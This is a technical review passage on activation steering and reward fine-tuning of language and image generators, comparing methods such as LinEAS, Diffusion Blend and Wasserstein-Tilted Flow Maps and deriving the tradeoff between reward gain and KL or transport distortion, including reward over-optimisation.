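In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that fitting layers one at a time ignores how each map affects later layers. Their method, LinEAS, trains the per-neuron maps of all layers together. It minimises the squared W2 distance between steered and target activations, summed over layers and neurons. They compared several methods on DeepSeek-7B, fitting the maps on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences.

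| Steering | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30% | 8.49 | 48.3% |
| Mean shift, middle layer | 4.72% | 8.73 | 44.8% |
| Mean shift, all layers | 0.07% | over 1,000 | 23.1% |
| AcT | 2.23% | 8.67 | 47.7% |
| LinEAS | 2.30% | 8.38 | 48.1% |

Shifting every layer ruined the model. Its toxicity fell to almost zero only because it produced random text, which is rarely toxic. Each shift is the smallest that matches the means at its layer, but the model probably failed because the shifts accumulated. Each transformer block adds its output to its input, so a shift at one layer is still present when the next layer's shift is added.

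LinEAS can also penalise the number of neurons it edits. On Qwen-7B, it kept its effect on toxicity while editing only about 1% of activations, and perplexity and MMLU were both better than when it edited all of them. For image styles, ten participants compared outputs from ITI-C, AcT and LinEAS and picked the one that best combined prompt and style while staying faithful to the unsteered image. They picked LinEAS 63% of the time. LinEAS takes longer to train than AcT (564 seconds compared with 16), and its loss still compares activations rather than outputs.

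Another approach is to leave most prompts unsteered. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adapts the steering strength to each input and penalises changes to the activations of control prompts. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) adds a detector to an image generator and applies the map only when the detector finds unsafe content. If the detector flags 3% of prompts, the other 97% produce exactly the same images as without steering, however strongly the later layers amplify an edit.

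## How much preference can be gained for how much distortion?

The first gains in reward require little distortion, and each further gain requires more. For the reward tilt, a short calculation gives the exact tradeoff. For image models, the evidence consists of automatic scores. The models being compared usually differ in both reward and distortion, so a higher reward alone doesn't show that a method is more efficient.

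### The price of one more unit of reward

Let R be the average reward under the reward tilt with scale λ, and K the KL divergence of the tilt from the base distribution. Raising λ by a small amount dλ multiplies the density of each sample x by 1 + (r(x) − R)dλ. The average of any function f(x) therefore changes at the rate Cov(f, r), the covariance of f and r under the current tilt. Setting f = r gives

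dR/dλ = Var(r).

The divergence is K = λR − log Z. Since log Z rises at the rate R,

dK/dλ = R + λVar(r) − R = λVar(r).

Dividing one rate by the other gives dR/dK = 1/λ, so reward rises at a rate of 1/λ per nat (the unit of KL when logarithms are natural). Near λ = 0, a small gain in reward adds almost no KL, while at λ = 4 reward rises by only a quarter of a unit per nat.

The curve of R against K is the *reward-distortion frontier*. The tilt maximises λE_q[r] − KL(q‖ρ_1), so no other distribution with the same KL has a higher average reward. In the toy case, with base N(0,1) and r(x) = x, the tilt has average reward λ and KL λ²/2. Raising the average reward from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 nats of KL, from 1 to 2 adds 1.5, and from 2 to 3 adds 2.5.

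The exchange rate is 1/λ for a transport penalty too. At any optimum, a small change that adds δ to the penalty must also add δ to λE_q[r]; otherwise, some small change would improve the objective. But the two penalties aren't comparable at equal λ, as the one-dimensional comparison showed.

### A ceiling on the gain

For many rewards there is a simple upper limit on what a given KL can buy. Let r̄ be the average reward of the base model. The reward is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if, for every λ,

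log E[exp(λ(r − r̄))] ≤ λ²σ²/2.

A Gaussian reward meets this condition with equality when σ is its standard deviation. Any reward that stays within an interval meets it with σ equal to half the interval's width.

Since λE_q[r] − KL(q‖ρ_1) is at most log Z, every output distribution q satisfies

E_q[r] − r̄ ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2 for every λ > 0.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2KL)/σ, which gives

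E_q[r] − r̄ ≤ σ√(2KL).

The toy case reaches this limit exactly, with σ = 1. The example of cats with reward 1 and dogs with reward 0 comes close. Moving from 50% to 75% cats gains 0.25, and the limit at that KL is 0.256.

The condition excludes rewards with large, rare errors, unless σ is far larger than the standard deviation. Suppose one base sample in a million has a reward of 1,000 and all the others have 0, so the standard deviation is 1. Raising the rare sample's share to 1% distorts the distribution by only 0.08 nats but raises the average reward by 10. This is about 25 times the largest gain possible at the same distortion for a Gaussian reward with the same standard deviation.

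The gain from transport has a similar limit. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gain is at most L times W2, because no sample's reward can change by more than L times the distance it moves. The toy case reaches this limit too.

### Choosing λ

In principle, a developer can choose λ by deciding how much reward must rise to justify each additional nat of KL. If the minimum is half a unit, λ should be 2. In practice, nobody knows how much a nat matters to users, and the KL between two image models is hard to measure. *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as a grid search over the regularisation weight, which takes a lot of compute because each value needs its own fine-tuning run.

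Reward scales also don't carry over between methods. Mammadov and colleagues used a scale of 30 for their own text-to-image model and 120,000 for their run of Adjoint Matching. The 30 applies after the reward gradient is rescaled to match the typical length of the base velocity. This rescaling continues throughout training, so the effective λ can drift. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* tried scales from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁹ with its higher-power penalties. Under a sixth-power penalty, that range changes the size of the control by a factor of only about 40.

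The stopping rule also affects steering strength, because if training stops early, the model has moved less from the base than its λ would eventually allow.

### Changing the KL weight after training

Diffusion Blend avoids some of the search. A developer fine-tunes one model at reward scale λ, then combines it with the base model at each sampling step:

drift = base drift + c × (fine-tuned drift − base drift).

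Setting c = 0 gives the base model and c = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Setting c = 2 is meant to approximate the model that training at scale 2λ would have produced.

The rule assumes that the optimal control is proportional to λ. This is exact in the toy case, where multiplying the control by c multiplies the reward gain by c and the path KL by c². In general, the control comes from the gradient of log E[exp(λr(X_1)) | X_t = x], which Cheng and colleagues replace with the gradient of λE[r(X_1) | X_t = x]. Their error bound is small late in the run, when the noisy image nearly determines the finished one. The bound grows when exp(λr) varies widely among the possible finished images, and they warn that the method might fail if the user weakens the KL penalty dramatically.

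The earlier example with two possible outputs, −1 and 1, shows how large the error can be. Halfway through the run, at x = 0, the exact guidance is 0.92 for λ = 1 and 1.97 for λ = 5. Multiplying the first by five gives 4.6, more than twice the correct 1.97, and dividing the second by five gives 0.39, less than half the correct 0.92.

Cheng and colleagues tested the rule on Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned for ImageReward on 25 prompts about coloured objects. At each strength, the blended model's average ImageReward on 25 new prompts was close to that of a model trained separately at that strength. The comparison measured only reward, so it doesn't show whether the blended and retrained models have the same distortion.

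The same idea can combine rewards. "Steering Diffusion Models as Optimal Transport" fine-tuned one model for ImageReward and another for VILA, an aesthetics score, and averaged their drifts while sampling. The results below are for equal weights.

| Model | ImageReward | VILA (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.22 | −0.15 |
| Average of the two networks' weights | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Average of the two drifts | 0.70 | 0.32 |
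| Model trained on the mixed reward | 0.75 | 0.34 |

Averaging the drifts recovered most of what a dedicated model achieves. But it requires running two networks at every step, which raised the time per image from 5.5 to 11.1 seconds.

### Transport against path KL on images

Mammadov and colleagues compared their transport method, Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps, with Adjoint Matching and Flow-GRPO. All three started from the same text-to-image flow map, used HPSv2 as the training reward, and had a budget of about 48 GPU-hours. The reward scores below are averages over 1,000 images from a pool of 100 prompts, and the diversity scores come from 16 images for each of 32 prompts. Every model used 50 network evaluations per image.

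| Model | HPSv2 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.274 | 21.58 | 0.997 | 0.281 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.303 | 22.06 | 1.210 | 0.250 |
| Adjoint Matching | 0.357 | 22.75 | 1.380 | 0.210 |
| Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps | 0.398 | 22.87 | 1.416 | 0.217 |

The transport method beats Adjoint Matching in every column. Because their diversity scores are close, this comparison is the best evidence in the table for transport. Flow-GRPO kept more diversity but gained much less reward, so it can't be ranked against the other two from the table alone.

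In a sweep over λ for the transport method, raising λ from 10 to 40 increased HPSv2 by 0.023 and reduced DreamSim diversity by 0.022, or about one point of reward gained per point of diversity lost. From the base model to the model in the table, the average was nearly two points of reward per point of diversity. Each further gain in reward therefore requires a larger loss of diversity, just as the theory predicts a larger increase in KL. Even at λ = 10, diversity would probably stay below Flow-GRPO's 0.250, so the sweep doesn't allow the two methods to be compared at equal diversity.

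Mammadov and colleagues ran the baselines themselves, with one set of hyperparameters for each in the table. They used a learning rate of 0.001 for their own method, 0.00002 for Adjoint Matching and 0.0001 for Flow-GRPO. Different methods need different settings, but without a sweep over each baseline's penalty, we can't tell whether a better-tuned baseline would have closed the gap.

The paper reports that the transport method reached Adjoint Matching's peak HPSv2 with 47 times less compute and Flow-GRPO's with 280 times less. If the baselines needed their full 48 GPU-hours to peak, the transport method took about one GPU-hour to match Adjoint Matching and ten GPU-minutes to match Flow-GRPO. The second ratio is larger partly because Flow-GRPO's peak was only slightly above the base model's score. Flow-GRPO also uses only reward values, while the other two methods use gradients. Neither ratio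 includes the compute needed to distill the flow map.

With fewer sampling steps, the raw diversity scores understate how much diversity steering removes. At four evaluations, the base model has a diversity of 0.426 and the transport model has 0.250, a loss of 41%, compared with 23% at 50 evaluations. The raw scores hide this loss because the transport model appears to match Flow-GRPO's diversity at a much higher reward, with an HPSv2 of 0.401.

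### A steeper price on ImageNet

The same team also fine-tuned a generator that takes one of 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of a text prompt. They scored 512 images from 32 of the classes. MFM and VFM are two other fine-tuning methods built on flow maps.

| Model | Evaluations | HPSv2 (training reward) | ImageReward | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 250 | 0.218 | −0.252 | 0.841 |
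| Adjoint Matching | 250 | 0.243 | 0.005 | 0.453 |
| MFM | 250 | 0.291 | 0.544 | 0.379 |
| Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps | 250 | 0.330 | 0.718 | 0.460 |
| VFM | 1 | 0.307 | 0.860 | 0.482 |
| Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps | 1 | 0.319 | 0.612 | 0.482 |

The transport method reduced diversity by 45%, from 0.841 to 0.460, and the other methods reduced it by about as much or more. A transport penalty therefore doesn't guarantee diversity at this reward scale.

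With one evaluation, VFM and the transport method have the same diversity. The transport method leads on HPSv2, its training reward, but VFM leads on ImageReward, which neither method trained on, and on PickScore (20.91 to 20.24).

The example images show why diversity is a poor measure of closeness to the base model. Starting from the same noise, Adjoint Matching produced images close to the base model's, while the transport method changed composition and colour. Yet the two methods have almost the same diversity score.

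### Comparing models at equal reward

Passaro and colleagues avoid part of this problem by evaluating each model at the first checkpoint that reaches a chosen reward. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval and on rendering requested text correctly. Their baseline was RAM with its usual velocity penalty at several strengths β. Their method adds a distributional penalty to RAM. They trained each setting with three random seeds. A lower FID means less drift from the base model.

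The table shows the results at a score of 0.96 on each task. The RAM results come from the setting with the least drift among those that reached 0.96 on all three seeds.

| Model | GenEval: FID from base | GenEval: diversity | Text: FID from base | Text: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| RAM, velocity penalty only | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| With MMD penalty | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
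| With Fréchet penalty | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| With DreamSim penalty | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

The paper's headline figures, up to 29% more diversity and up to 12% less drift, come from different versions of the method. The DreamSim version increased diversity on GenEval by 29%, from 0.174 to 0.225. It was trained with one branch of the DreamSim network and evaluated with another, which makes the test fairer but not fully independent. The largest cuts in drift were on the text task, where the Fréchet version's FID was 12% lower than RAM's at the same β.

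The MMD version is the most convincing because its penalty uses no perceptual encoder. On GenEval, it had 13% more diversity and 8% lower FID than RAM. At the slightly lower score of 0.95, it had 9% more diversity than RAM with a stronger velocity penalty, and the difference in FID was within the variation between seeds.

Matching the reward also changes how older methods compare. At a GenEval score of 0.95, a Flow-GRPO model had an FID of 114, about the same as the best RAM setting, but lower diversity (0.155 versus 0.184). DiffusionNFT and AWM, two faster methods, had FIDs of 144 and 159. These results come from single checkpoints, so they are weaker evidence than the three-seed averages.

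A calculation from the frontier suggests that much of this distortion is avoidable. Raising the average of a score between 0 and 1 from 0.63, the base model's GenEval score, to 0.95 requires a KL of at least 0.29 nats per image on average. The minimum is higher when prompts vary in difficulty. If GenEval marks each image only as pass or fail, the ideal tilt makes correct images more common without changing their relative frequencies. Diversity should then fall only to the extent that correct images are more alike than incorrect ones. Measuring the diversity of the base model's correct images would show how much of the drop in diversity from 0.302 to about 0.2 was necessary.

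### How much of the base model survives

*Improved techniques* also reports coverage and recall of the base model's images for its experiments on FLUX.2-Klein. All models were trained on HPSv2 for 500 iterations. The rows for deterministic adjoint matching give the power of the control penalty and the number of steps in the backward sweep.

| Method | HPSv2 (training reward) | ImageReward | LPIPS diversity | Coverage | Recall |
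|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.290 | 1.074 | 0.505 | – | – |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.458 | 1.556 | 0.401 | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| ReFL-5 | 0.466 | 1.473 | 0.431 | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Quadratic, 1 step | 0.413 | 1.470 | 0.448 | 37.6% | 12.9% |
| Quadratic, 3 steps | 0.422 | 1.505 | 0.454 | 30.6% | 5.7% |
| Fourth power, 3 steps | 0.449 | 1.557 | 0.432 | 22.4% | 4.2% |
| Sixth power, 1 step | 0.470 | 1.531 | 0.424 | 13.9% | 1.2% |
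| Quadratic, all 20 steps | 0.382 | 1.160 | 0.449 | 26.2% | 10.6% |

The fairest comparisons are between rows with similar rewards. The fourth-power version with three steps nearly matches DRaFT on HPSv2 and equals it on ImageReward, with almost three times the coverage. The sixth-power version scores slightly higher than ReFL on both metrics, with about three times the coverage. The models with the highest coverage have noticeably lower HPSv2, so comparing them with DRaFT or ReFL would overstate the advantage.

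Recall is very low for every method, and the best model in the table recovers 13% of the base model's images by this measure. The coverage and recall values are hard to interpret because the table doesn't include them for a second batch of images from the base model, which would show the highest scores one could expect.

The full backward sweep comes closest to solving the drift-relative transport problem, but it performed poorly, with lower reward, coverage and recall than the quadratic one-step version. The paper attributes this partly to errors that accumulate over the run, and slower training could also explain it. The method's good results come from approximations whose distance from the transport optimum is unknown.

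On the smaller SiT-XL/2 model, shortening the sweep also mattered more than removing the noise from the sampler. With a ten-step sweep and a quadratic penalty, the stochastic version scored 0.319 on HPSv2 and the deterministic version scored 0.316. Their full-sweep versions scored 0.279 and 0.290, respectively.

### When a higher reward stops meaning better images

*Reward over-optimisation* happens when a learned reward r(x) keeps rising while the true quality people want, g(x), stops improving or falls. Under the reward tilt, the average of g changes with λ at the rate Cov(g, r). It rises while g and r are positively correlated among the steered model's current samples, and falls once they are negatively correlated.

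In the toy case, suppose the learned reward is x but the true quality is x − x²/4, so the reward overstates the quality of large values.

| λ | Learned reward | True quality | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.25 | 8 |

The best choice is λ = 2. At λ = 4, the model has diverged from the base model by 8 nats and is no better than it. A KL penalty prevents this only if the developer makes it strong enough, and the developer can't tell from the learned reward when λ has passed 2.

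KL does limit the damage, because the sub-Gaussian bound applies to the true quality g as well as to r. If g lies between 0 and 1, its average can fall by at most √(KL/2). This limit is 0.1 at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats the bound allows a fall from 1 to 0, so it guarantees nothing. Small changes to many features can add up to 2 nats, for example when 100 independent coordinates each shift by a fifth of a standard deviation.

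A small KL doesn't guarantee that the gain in reward is real, either. In the one-in-a-million example, if the reward of 1,000 is an error, the whole gain of 10 is false, although true quality barely changes because only 1% of samples are affected. A limit on W2 can also allow errors such as a hand with a sixth finger.

Passaro and colleagues varied the penalty strength β and found that a stronger penalty reduced distortion up to a point, but too strong a penalty kept the model from reliably reaching high scores. On the text task, raising β from 2 to 4 cut FID from 219 to 138 at the same reward and raised diversity from 0.128 to 0.185. Raising it to 5 changed little, and at 6 the model no longer reached a score of 0.96 on every seed. On GenEval, the model did not reliably reach even 0.95 at β = 4. These runs follow the usual practice of approximating KL with a velocity penalty, so they don't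 establish the limits of an exact KL penalty.

Held-out scores give an earlier warning of over-optimization than the training reward does. In the text-to-image comparison, the transport method's gain on HPSv2 over the base model was 49% larger than Adjoint Matching's, but its gains on PickScore and ImageReward were only about 10% larger, so most of the extra HPSv2 gain may be specific to that score. On FLUX.2-Klein, moving from the quadratic three-step version to the sixth-power one-step version raised HPSv2 from 0.422 to 0.470, but ImageReward rose only from 1.505 to 1.531, the PickScore and aesthetics scores fell slightly, and coverage, which measures variety, dropped by more than half.

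These held-out scores are not independent measures, though. PickScore and HPSv2 are both built on CLIP, so they can make the same mistakes, and HPSv2 did barely better than chance in Hong and colleagues' test with visibly flawed images. None of the scores in these image comparisons is a human rating. In all three papers, the team proposing the new method also ran the main baselines. An independent test in which people rated images from models at the same distance from the base model would be much stronger evidence.

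Distributional penalties can stop a model from generating nearly the same picture every time, but they don't correct a reward that gives the wrong pictures high scores. They also pull the model toward the base distribution, which, as Passaro and colleagues acknowledge, preserves the pretrained model's biases along with its diversity.
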